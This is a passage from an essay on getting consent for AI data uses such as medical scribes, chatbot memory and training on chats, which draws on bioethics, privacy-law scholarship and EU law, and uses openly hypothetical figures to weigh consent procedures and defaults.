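> The company would also like to keep the recording for a year, let its staff listen to it and use it to train its software. That won't help with your care, and the company can't undo the training later. You can say no to this and still have the software write your notes. May the company do this?

The two questions take about 40 seconds to say. If the patient agrees, the receptionist asks her to explain what will happen to her recording, corrects any mistake and asks once more. If she still thinks the training is part of her care, the clinic records a "no" to training. For note-taking, she only needs to know that the visit is being recorded and that a company will receive the audio.

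In the exam room, the doctor asks everyone present, "May I switch the recorder on? Tell me any time you'd like it off." In California she has to ask at every visit, and a reminder that the recorder is on is not enough. The clinic repeats the full explanation only once a year or when the vendor changes its practices.

If the patient wants to stop, she says "off". The doctor presses the button where the patient can see it and asks whether to delete what the software has recorded so far. The doctor also offers to switch the software off before asking about drugs, sex or mental health. Lawrence and colleagues similarly suggest letting patients accept the tool for routine visits but not for sensitive ones.

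Patients can refuse without penalty only if the clinic has left time for it. Suppose the scribe saves five minutes a visit, and the clinic has shortened its appointments to match. If 3 of a doctor's 20 patients refuse, she finishes 15 minutes late, and the third may well notice that she is running behind. The clinic should therefore keep some slack in the schedule. It also needs a contract that lets it use the scribe without letting the vendor train AI on patients' data. If the vendor won't agree to that, asking the second question is dishonest, and the clinic should look for another vendor.

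### A procedure for a chatbot

A chatbot company can't put a receptionist in front of each user, but it can choose its moment. Memory first matters when the software is about to save something. Suppose Ana asks for flights to Lisbon and mentions her epilepsy. Below the answer she sees:

> Save a note that you have epilepsy and use it in later chats? You can see and delete your notes in Settings.

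The two buttons, "Save" and "Don't save", are the same size. She can judge this request because she can see both the fact and its use, whereas at sign-up she would have had to imagine them. After she has answered a few of these requests and seen what the notes look like, the company can ask whether to save other details automatically, with a separate choice for health and other private subjects.

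Training first matters when the company wants to copy a chat into its training data. At sign-up Ana has typed nothing and wants to get started. A week later she knows what sort of things she tells the chatbot, and the company can ask her when she opens the app, before she begins a task:

> May we use your chats to train our models? Training changes the model that everyone uses, but it does not help the chatbot remember you. Our staff may read some chats. Once a model is trained, we cannot remove what it learned from your chats. If you say no, the chatbot will work just as it does now.

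Neither answer is preselected, and closing the window counts as "no". Anyone who says yes then gets one more question: "Your friend uses this chatbot too. Could your chats affect the answers she gets?" If Ana answers "No, only mine", the company explains her mistake and lets her choose again.

The question requires her to work something out because people can repeat a fact without seeing what follows from it. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of factual questions right, but only about 35% of participants got the one question that required an inference right.

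The medical trials support this procedure less than they support the clinic's, because the clearest gains came from contact with another person. A company would have to test whether a correction on a screen works as well.

### Four measurements

Suppose the company tries the training question on 1,000 users before launch. Half of them, chosen at random, see a brief version: "May we use your chats to improve our models?" The other half see the full version. All the results below are invented.

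| Measurement | Result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Users who agreed to the full version and know, a week later, that it affects other people's chatbots | 182 of 260 (70%) | Below 90% |
| Agreement after the brief and full versions | 350 of 500 (70%) and 260 of 500 (52%) | A gap of more than 5 points, if the company wants to use the brief version |
| Users of the full version who change their answer a month later | 39 of 260 from yes to no (15%); 12 of 240 from no to yes (5%) | Yes changes to no clearly more often than the reverse |
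| Median time to accept and to refuse | 4 seconds and 11 seconds | Refusing takes extra steps |

The first result would be respectable in medicine. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* describes an American genomic study in which 25% of participants did not remember signing a consent form and 54% could not correctly say with whom they had allowed researchers to share their data. The company should also test some users straight away, to distinguish those who forgot from those who never understood. If 95% know the answer at once and 70% a week later, users need a reminder more than a new screen. The company should also test users who refused, because some may have turned down something they would have accepted had they understood it. Gouda and colleagues did not test this group.

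The 18-point gap shows that many people agree to the brief version only because of what it leaves out. To learn which omissions matter, the company could include or omit each of three facts independently: that staff may read chats, that other people's chatbots change, and that finished models keep what they have learned. If 100 users saw each of the eight resulting versions, the company could compare 400 people who saw a given fact with 400 who did not. A clinic could do the same with the vendor's name, the storage period and training.

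Some people will change their answers for no particular reason, but a similar share of those who said yes and those who said no should do so. Here, people who said yes were three times as likely to change their answer as people who said no. This suggests that the first request pushed people towards yes, unless they heard bad news about the company between the two requests. The company has to ask the second time without showing the earlier answer, and it has to act on the new one.

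Response times need careful interpretation because people who refuse may think for longer. The company should therefore also count the taps needed to accept and to refuse. If accepting takes one tap and refusing takes three, the procedure fails regardless of how quickly people respond.

### Where to draw the line

The first measurement should determine whether the company may launch, because if people don't know that they are helping to change a model for everyone, many of them have not given permission for that. The other three can show that a question is misleading or loaded and needs fixing.

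The choice of 90% is a moral judgement that no statistic can justify. If a million people say yes, a 90% standard allows for up to 100,000 who don't know what they have agreed to, while a 95% standard allows for up to 50,000. Raising the standard may mean a slower launch, less data and a slightly worse model. A survey can estimate these quantities, but the company still has to decide how many people it is acceptable to use without their real agreement to improve a product for the rest. Launching without stating a number is also a moral judgement. The 90% used here reflects the view that training is useful but rarely urgent, and that people lose almost nothing by staying out of it.

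The company should publish its passing threshold before it sees the results, and preferably let someone outside the company set it. Beskow and Weinfurt recommend nearly the opposite order. They advise research teams to find out how many people would pass before choosing a threshold, because such figures strongly influence judgement. One member of their own panel illustrated the danger, saying that seeing how many people got a question wrong made you reconsider how important the information was. But a fact doesn't become less important to a decision because it is hard to explain. An early trial can help the company improve the explanation and may reveal that a question was badly worded, but the company shouldn't drop a question just because many people got it wrong. Other panel members had a better reason for shortening the list. They doubted that one item, an American law on genetic discrimination,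 had ever been essential.

### Whether this costs too much

Several of Beskow and Weinfurt's experts worried about the resources required. One pointed out that a team that spends all its time on further explanation might enrol only half as many people. This is a good objection for low-risk uses, since people shouldn't have to pass a quiz before a chatbot remembers which foods they dislike. The procedure should be more demanding when a mistake could do more harm or would be harder to undo, and when more of the benefit goes to someone other than the person consenting.

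| Use | Request | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering tastes in food | One line with an undo button | A sample of users once a year |
| A scribe that only writes notes and deletes the audio the same day | One explanation a year and a short question at each visit | One patient in twenty explains it back |
| Training on ordinary chats | The full screen | One question to everyone who agrees |
| Training on therapy sessions | A conversation with someone other than the therapist, and a day to decide | Everyone explains it back, and nobody who fails is included |

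The measurements cost a large company very little, because a random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points, whether the product has a hundred thousand users or 700 million. Emanuel made a similar argument about medicine in *Study needed on consent process*, an interview about his 2004 review. He thought studies costing a few million dollars would show which consent methods worked best, at a time when the country was spending billions on clinical research.

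Staff time is a more serious cost. For a doctor with 1,500 patients and 4,600 visits a year, if the explanation and check take a receptionist 90 seconds per patient, they add up to 37.5 hours a year. The doctor's five-second question at each visit adds another 6.4. But if the scribe saves the doctor one minute a visit, she gains about 77 hours a year, which is more than the 44 hours the clinic spends on consent.

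The chatbot company would also lose data, because the share of users who agree would be 18 percentage points lower with the full question than with the brief one. This may well be the biggest drawback for the company, but it can't fairly count those users' chats as a loss from asking properly, because they say no once they know what they are being asked.

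## How much consent can justify

A company could ask a clear question, favour neither answer and check that people understood, and still be asking them to accept something the company shouldn't do. In medicine, someone else would normally have reviewed the proposal before any patient saw it.

*What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (Emanuel, Wendler and Grady, 2000) lists seven requirements for research on people, in the order they arise. The study must be worth doing, and its methods must be able to answer its question. Researchers must choose participants fairly. They must keep the risks as low as they can and in proportion to the benefits. People with no connection to the study must then review it, with the power to change or stop it. Researchers ask for consent only after that. The last requirement is to keep treating people with respect, for instance by telling them about newly discovered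 risks.

"What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?" argues that informed consent is never enough to make a study ethical. Consent isn't always necessary either, since doctors may test emergency treatments on unconscious patients under strict rules. The paper calls for outside reviewers because even well-meaning researchers hope to finish quickly, win funding and advance their careers, which can distort their judgement without their noticing.

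A chatbot company has similar hopes but usually no such reviewers. European law requires companies to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, but they carry out the assessments themselves. The user who sees the pop-up may well be the first outsider to consider a plan to train on chats. Her consent is often the company's only evidence that the practice is acceptable, which one person reading a pop-up can hardly judge. In a reviewed trial, others have already found the study acceptable before a participant decides whether she wants to join.

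In a hypothetical example, companies propose 100 new uses of people's chats, 10 of which are a bad deal for users. If users unknowingly accept a bad deal 60% of the time, each ends up with six on average. Consent screens that halve this rate would reduce the average to three. Reviewers who block eight of the ten would reduce it to 1.2, even with the original screens. For the same reason, a patient in a reviewed trial who misunderstands randomisation, as about half do, is probably in less danger than a user who misunderstands an unreviewed practice of similar risk.

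Some AI companies would have trouble meeting two of the seven requirements. Emanuel and colleagues say that reviewers weighing a study's risks against its benefits shouldn't count payment or unrelated services as benefits, because a large enough payment would then outweigh any risk. By the same rule, a company could not defend training on private chats by pointing out that the chatbot is free. Fair selection also forbids researchers from choosing people merely because they are convenient or less able to protect themselves. OpenAI trains on personal accounts by default and exempts business customers, even though those customers have lawyers to protect them and will benefit from better models as much as anyone.

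Outside review can be lighter for AI systems than for drug trials. An AI company can point out that a drug trial might kill someone and training on recipes won't, and a full committee for every software change would be absurd. Emanuel and colleagues allow a quicker review when the risk is low, and outsiders could review each kind of use once instead of reviewing each change. Consent works as well as it does in medicine partly because many other safeguards support it.

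### Waiving a rule that already exists

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. People have a duty not to cut each other open, and a patient who agrees to surgery sets that duty aside for one surgeon and one operation. The surgeon must still be competent and keep the patient's secrets. Lerner explains in a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), that the standard of consent should therefore depend on which duty the patient waives. Open-heart surgery, for example, calls for a higher standard than taking a pulse.

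Consent waives a duty that a company owes the user. If a company has no duty to keep chats out of its training data, asking for consent is only a courtesy. If it does have that duty, the user's consent waives it for the purpose described, but the company must still meet its other duties, such as keeping the user's pictures off public websites.

Manson and O'Neill also doubt that it helps to sort information into kinds, such as private, public or genetic, and would rather ask what people do with it. That seems right in Ana's case. The note "has epilepsy" helps her when a chatbot uses it to avoid an overnight flight, but it could seriously harm her if an insurer used it to raise her premium. A rule about health information would treat both uses alike.

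Lerner complains that the book discusses almost no real cases, which makes it hard to see how to apply the theory. This is a bigger problem for AI than for surgery. Everyone agreed that it was wrong to cut strangers open long before anyone wrote a consent form, but there was no settled rule about learning from millions of private conversations. Asking users to click can't settle what companies owe them, because that has to be decided before a user can waive any of it.

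The theory may also set too low a standard for companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manson and O'Neill's work supports an argument that patients don't have to hear about or understand the risks, as long as they can easily find the information if they suspect abuse. That might be enough in a hospital with a complaints office, but a chatbot user whose words have been used to train a model will probably never notice any reason to suspect abuse.

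### A licence that regulators can cancel

Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), is more pessimistic about consent than Manson and O'Neill. He thinks most consent in privacy law is a fiction. In the United States, a company commonly publishes a policy and treats anyone who doesn't opt out as having agreed. In Europe, companies more often ask for a click. Solove thinks the click is better in some ways but worse in one. A company with a record of a million clicks may feel entitled to do more with the data than a company relying on silence, which has reason to be cautious because nobody really believes that silence means yes.

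Solove's remedy is to admit that this consent is a fiction and let it permit less. He uses the term "murky consent" for doubtful consent that should license only limited data use. A company could lose this licence by breaking any of four duties. It must ask in a way that suits the risk, without tricks. It must not use data in ways that people wouldn't reasonably expect. It must put users' interests before its own, and it must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk. Solove compares the last duty to product safety, where people may choose to become firefighters or buy unhealthy food but can't agree to the risks of flammable products or tainted food.

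Solove gives AI training as one example of an unexpected use. Many people will accept it if a company adds a sentence to the privacy policy or shows them a consent screen. But the licence Solove describes would not cover the training if they would not reasonably have expected it.

People's reasonable expectations can shift, however, because companies help to create them. Once most chatbots train on chats, users will come to expect it, much as doctors' common practice of staying silent once set the standard for what they had to tell patients. Solove partly addresses this problem by insisting that regulators must not defer to companies about what is reasonable.

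The duty to put users first is also hard to interpret. A strict reading might forbid training altogether, since the company gains so much, while a loose one forbids very little, because any company can say that better models serve its users. A middle reading would require the company to choose the version of a practice that burdens users least. Anthropic would then have needed a good reason to make users who allowed training also accept five years of storage.

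Solove wants companies to feel uneasy about using data on the strength of murky consent. But this uncertainty may deter the wrong companies. A start-up may drop a harmless feature, while a large company with many lawyers carries on and pays the occasional fine. Solove accepts that his plan would fail if enforcement were weak.

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, objects to Solove's proposal to tie the method of consent to the level of risk, because he doesn't make clear where low risk ends and high risk begins. She also argues that if a company relies on consent to justify what it does, the consent should be valid whatever the risk. She finds more hope in contract law than Solove does. In *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), a federal appeals court refused to presume that a person who clicks a box has noticed everything on the page, let alone the terms behind a link. Some other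 courts have looked closely at what a consumer would have seen before deciding whether the consumer agreed.

Elvy is right that something that isn't an agreement doesn't become one because the risk is low. But if companies had to get valid consent for every trivial use, people would soon face more requests than they could consider, as Ana does with her 920 meetings a year. It would be more honest to permit trivial uses under a general rule and not call that consent.

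Solove goes too far when he dismisses most attempts to improve consent. His best argument is that nobody can think carefully about requests from thousands of organisations. But people can think carefully about a few requests, especially when someone explains the choice and corrects their misunderstandings. A request to train an AI system on their private conversations could be one of those few.

### When refusing changes nothing

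Companies may learn what a person wanted to keep private even if she refuses every request for her data. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant. Analysts worked out which purchases set apart the women on its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases among everyone else.

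The arithmetic is simple. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, 60% of pregnant customers buy a certain mix of lotions and vitamins, and 3% of the others do. The chance that someone who buys the mix is pregnant is

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29.

The shop needs the registry mainly for the 60% figure, which it could estimate to within about two percentage points from 2,000 typical members. If Ana refuses to join, the figure stays the same, and one trip to the shop still raises its estimate of the chance that she is pregnant from 2% to 29%. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who agree to share their data make the choice for everyone who resembles them.

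They conclude that consent is largely irrelevant to this kind of threat. For chatbots that is only partly true. By refusing to let her chats be used for training, Ana keeps her words away from some reviewers and out of a model that might repeat them. But the company can still learn from other people's chats that questions about ginger, coffee and looser dresses tend to go together, and then apply that pattern to her. To prevent this, she would need to be able to refuse the inference itself, no matter whose data the software learned it from. A company could offer this by leaving her account out whenever it looks for pregnant users.

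Barocas and Nissenbaum want to keep consent. They recommend medicine as a model because a person's signature there is "not the sole gatekeeper of welfare".

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) makes a related argument, that people can't give informed consent to what a model will produce because they can't foresee it. For example, a voice actor agrees to record speech for a system that reads audiobooks, but the trained model could also use her voice to endorse a politician or spread hatred. But people can validly consent to a drug trial whose risks nobody fully knows, and the actor doesn't have to predict each sentence if her contract limits the model to audiobooks. She does need someone to enforce that limit, which would protect her more than being able to foresee what the model might say.

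### Choices that affect other people

Salomé Viljoen, a law professor, thinks the trouble begins with treating data as a matter between one person and one company. In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, she calls that relationship vertical. She calls the relationship between people who share some feature horizontal, and data about one of them reveals something about the others. For example, a woman who sends her saliva to a genetic testing company also reveals facts about her brothers. "I cannot consent on behalf of another," Viljoen writes, "yet this is what functionally happens in the digital economy all the time."

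The main example in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) concerns household water use. A company, Watercorp, records every time a household boils a kettle or waters its herbs. It might use the records to help people save water, but it might also sell what it learns to insurers and employers. A public authority, Waterorg, collects the same data in a drought-prone region to share water fairly when supplies run low. A resident named Cate objects to Waterorg's plan because she fears the authority will use the data against her.

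If the law gives each household a right to refuse, Cate gains little, because Waterorg can estimate her habits from similar households nearby. Yet if many people refuse, Waterorg may plan badly, and people in the driest and poorest districts will suffer most. A right to refuse also treats Watercorp and Waterorg alike, although Watercorp wants to make money and Waterorg wants to keep taps running. Viljoen concludes that people should settle such questions together, through institutions accountable to them, and judge each use by whether it makes people more or less equal.

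Another of her examples is harder for defenders of consent to answer. An app collects data about its users' tattoos, and the data is then used to help detain suspected gang members. The users might have fully understood what they agreed to, and even been paid. But the people detained never agreed to anything, so a better consent screen would not help them.

When decisions are collective, a majority may vote to use a minority's secrets. Viljoen acknowledges that some minority interests need special protection, and relies on constitutional limits to restrain a body like Waterorg. Chatbot training also may not often resemble the drought. Others may go short of water if Cate and her neighbours refuse, but the next model will be almost exactly as good if Ana does, and a company that lacks enough conversations about epilepsy can pay people to provide them. Collective rules could therefore limit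 what companies may ask for without taking away anyone's right to refuse. For example, a legislature might ban training on therapy sessions and let each user decide about ordinary chats.

### Who decides if the user doesn't

Defenders of consent argue that without it, companies would decide for users, or officials would if the law imposed detailed rules instead. Solove takes this argument seriously even though he calls most consent a fiction. Some people want to trade their data for a discount, or want an app to track them because they like what it does. If the law overrode every hasty or badly informed choice, people would rarely choose anything. He quotes the legal scholar Nancy Kim, who argues that human limitations don't justify taking people's decisions away from them.

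The Stanford Encyclopedia describes another reason for consent that bioethicists rarely explore, that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control. Patients depend on doctors who know far more than they do, and the power to refuse limits that dependence. Users of a chatbot that has information about their diagnoses and marriages are in a similar position. Even if the company behaves perfectly, they depend on its good will unless they can refuse.

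Most people would object to a doctor who treated them against their will, even under excellent supervision. This is a strong argument for letting people refuse, even if a regulator could prevent abuse without anyone's consent by inspecting the company so often that it had no arbitrary power left. It gives much less support to the idea that clicking "agree" can justify whatever the company does next.

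### The force of an uninformed no

If a patient refuses surgery because he is mistaken about a medical fact, the surgeon still may not operate by force, although the same mistake could have invalidated his consent. This difference makes sense if consent is a waiver. Consent has to meet certain conditions because it lifts a prohibition, whereas a person doesn't need to know much to leave the prohibition in place by refusing.

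Suppose Ana refuses to let an AI company train on her chats because she wrongly believes her employer would see them. The company may explain her mistake and ask her once more, but it can't go ahead on the ground that she would have agreed if she were better informed. She doesn't have to give a reason for refusing.

Some philosophers would allow the surgeon to operate. Joel Feinberg argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves when they aren't really acting voluntarily. But his argument depends on protecting the person whose refusal the state ignores. Training on Ana's chats against her will would mostly benefit other people, so the company should respect her refusal even if Feinberg is right about surgery.

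A person's refusal binds a company only where the company needed her permission, so she can't ask a chatbot a question and forbid the company to process it.

This difference between yes and no matters a great deal for default settings. Suppose that, of 1,000 users who never open their settings, 800 wouldn't mind having their chats used for training and 200 would. If training is on by default, the company uses the chats of 200 people against their wishes. If it is off, the company misses the chats of the 800 who wouldn't have minded. Someone who only counts mistakes will prefer to leave it on.

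Training on the chats of the 200 users who would refuse is a worse mistake than missing the chats of the 800 who would agree. The 200 have a complaint against the company, while the 800 lose almost nothing and the company had no claim on their chats. Strictly speaking, when training is on by default, the company has permission from none of the 1,000, because correctly guessing that someone would agree is not the same as getting her agreement. So if training needs permission, it should be off until a user switches it on, even when most users are probably willing.

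A default can be justified on grounds other than consent. Some countries take organs from the dead unless they objected while alive, and supporters often call this "presumed" consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the policy may not need consent at all, because the organ helps the recipient far more than its removal harms the dead donor. An AI company could defend training by default in the same way, but it would have to show that the benefits are large, that the harm is small and that volunteers' data would not be enough, and it should stop telling people that they agreed.

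### What European law uses instead of consent

European data protection law already lets companies justify using personal data without consent. It lists six grounds for using such data, and Pistilli and Trevelin point out that consent has not been the only one since at least 1995. The ground that matters most for AI training is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, a company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

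These people can object, but normally only for reasons to do with their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds. An objection from a user who simply doesn't want to take part may therefore fail, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a refusal needs no reasons. The law is stricter about health data, for which the company needs explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, as well as legitimate interests. Ana's sentence about epilepsy is health data. Sentences like it can easily turn up in a chat about shift work, and filters will miss some of them.

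In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how these rules apply to AI models. The Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests, for example to build a chatbot that assists users, but it wants regulators to examine each case. A developer that could reach its goal with less personal data doesn't need the rest. The Board also held that a company can't prove people expected a use just by mentioning it in a privacy policy. This partly answers the worry that companies create the expectations regulators then judge them by.

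The Board lists safeguards that may tip the balance in a company's favour. They include an opt-out that requires no reasons, a delay between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and measures to stop the model from repeating what it has memorised. The Board also warns that if a company trains a model unlawfully, its later use of the model may be unlawful too. This does not apply if the model is anonymous, which means that the chance of getting anyone's personal data out of it must be insignificant.

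In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the balancing test to Meta's plan to train AI on the public posts of adults who used Facebook and Instagram in Europe. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the court to stop the plan, and the court refused. On a preliminary examination, the judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder way to pursue it that would be equally effective. They gave weight to the posts already being public. Meta had also told users about the plan, and users could object or make their posts private.

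The court did not ask whether users wanted the training. According to noyb's survey, very few of Meta's German users did, but a company can rely on legitimate interests without users' support. The ruling also came in urgent proceedings, where judges have little time for evidence. It is a poor precedent for chats because someone who tells a chatbot about her seizures has not chosen an audience of strangers the way a person who posts in public has.

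The balancing test resembles the review that Emanuel and colleagues describe, because it covers purpose, necessity and harm. It is weaker because the company applies the test to itself, and a regulator or court usually reviews the result only later, if at all. It is also weaker because the company's interest can be purely commercial, whereas a medical study has to produce something of value to society.

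The European Union may soon write this approach into law. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, supporters of the Commission's November 2025 package expect it to save €5 billion by 2029. The part on AI deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the part on data protection has not become law. In October, the Council backed an article on AI that would let companies rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent. Many providers already do this, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, although lawyers disagree about whether the law allows it. The article would mainly settle that dispute.

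The Council of the EU describes its changes as simplification (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The privacy group noyb calls them "digital expropriation" and sees massive loopholes for AI (*AI*, 2026). Other campaigners speak of a blanket permission, Ströbele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). That description seems too strong if the new article refers to legitimate interests in their present form, because a company would presumably still have to weigh its interest against its users'. But naming AI in the law could make regulators and courts less willing to find that a company got the balance wrong.

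White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council would at least keep the current definition of personal data. A narrower definition would have removed some data from the law's scope. Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October.

### Four uses and a shrinking permission

Solove's licence, Manson and O'Neill's waiver and the Stanford Encyclopedia's account all suggest that consent should permit less as it becomes weaker and as the stakes rise. This is possible even though valid consent either permits an act or doesn't, because a single yes usually covers several acts, and a person may understand only some of them. For example, someone who taps "Accept" to switch on meeting notes has permitted the notes and perhaps nothing else on the screen.

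A company seldom knows whether a particular yes is real consent, and the more harm it would do by acting on a false one, the surer it should be. Let q be the share of yeses that are real and h the harm of relying on one that isn't. The average harm per yes is (1 − q)h, so keeping it within an acceptable limit L requires q to be at least 1 − L/h. If L is 0.3, at least 70% of yeses must be real when h is 1, 90% when h is 3, and 97% when h is 10. Nobody can measure h this precisely, and a person can be wronged without being harmed, but the formula shows why one standard of consent can't suit every use.

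Elvy's complaint that the line between low and high risk is unclear applies here too. A company can avoid much of the difficulty by asking who benefits, who receives the data and whether it can undo the use. The table applies these questions to four uses. A weak yes comes from someone who skimmed the screen but knew roughly what she was switching on, whereas a person who never noticed a default setting has not consented.

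| Use | A weak yes permits | A clear yes also permits | Her yes can't permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Writing notes, then deleting the audio | Keeping the audio for a stated time | Recording someone else who refused |
| Memory | Keeping facts she stated, for her own chats | Keeping sensitive facts and inferences | Keeping a file on her relatives |
| Training | Fixing faults in the service she uses | Training on her ordinary chats | Using secrets that others told her in confidence |
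| Sale | Nothing | Passing named data to a named buyer for one purpose | Using the data against other people |

Transcription is the easiest case. A patient who nods when her doctor mentions a note-taking tool hasn't thought much about it, but a brief question is enough because the notes benefit her and the doctor can delete the audio that evening. Her nod is no longer enough if the visit turns to drug use or abuse, or if the vendor keeps the audio for its own purposes.

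Weak consent to an AI's memory feature can justify storing some notes about a person but not others. If Ana switched the feature on without much thought, the company can still reasonably remember that she dislikes coriander, because she would lose very little if she hadn't wanted that remembered. Storing a guess that she is pregnant could harm her much more, so the company should first get her clear, separate consent.

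Current practice falls furthest short when companies train models on people's data. Weak consent is not enough for training, because others receive most of the benefit and nobody can fully undo the result. Many companies don't have even weak consent from users who left a default setting unchanged. The honest options are to ask properly and accept that fewer people will agree, or to rely on a basis such as legitimate interests and defend the training on its merits, with outside review and an opt-out that requires no reasons. Meta at least argued its case in Cologne on legitimate interests. A company that trains by default and then says its users consented is claiming consent it never asked for.

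The second option also has a limit. It may justify training on public posts or recipes, where people lose little. Training on a confession to a chatbot is much harder to justify, because the person had good reason to expect privacy and the company could manage without the data. Using chats like that should require explicit consent, obtained after a review of whether anyone needs the data at all.

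The idea that consent can justify a use is hardest to defend when people sell their data. Suppose a data broker offers a woman with epilepsy $50 for a year of her chats, which it will sell to an insurer. The broker explains everything, she understands it, and she wants the money. A defender of consent will say that this is her own business. That is a reasonable view as far as her own interests go, since adults often make worse bargains.

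But the insurer already knows that she has epilepsy, because she has just told it. It is paying to learn what people with epilepsy tend to ask, so that it can recognise others who haven't mentioned the condition and charge them more. However good her consent is, it doesn't cover those people. A legislature should decide whether insurers may buy such data. If a hospital wanted the same chats for a seizure study that independent reviewers had approved, the decision could be left to her.
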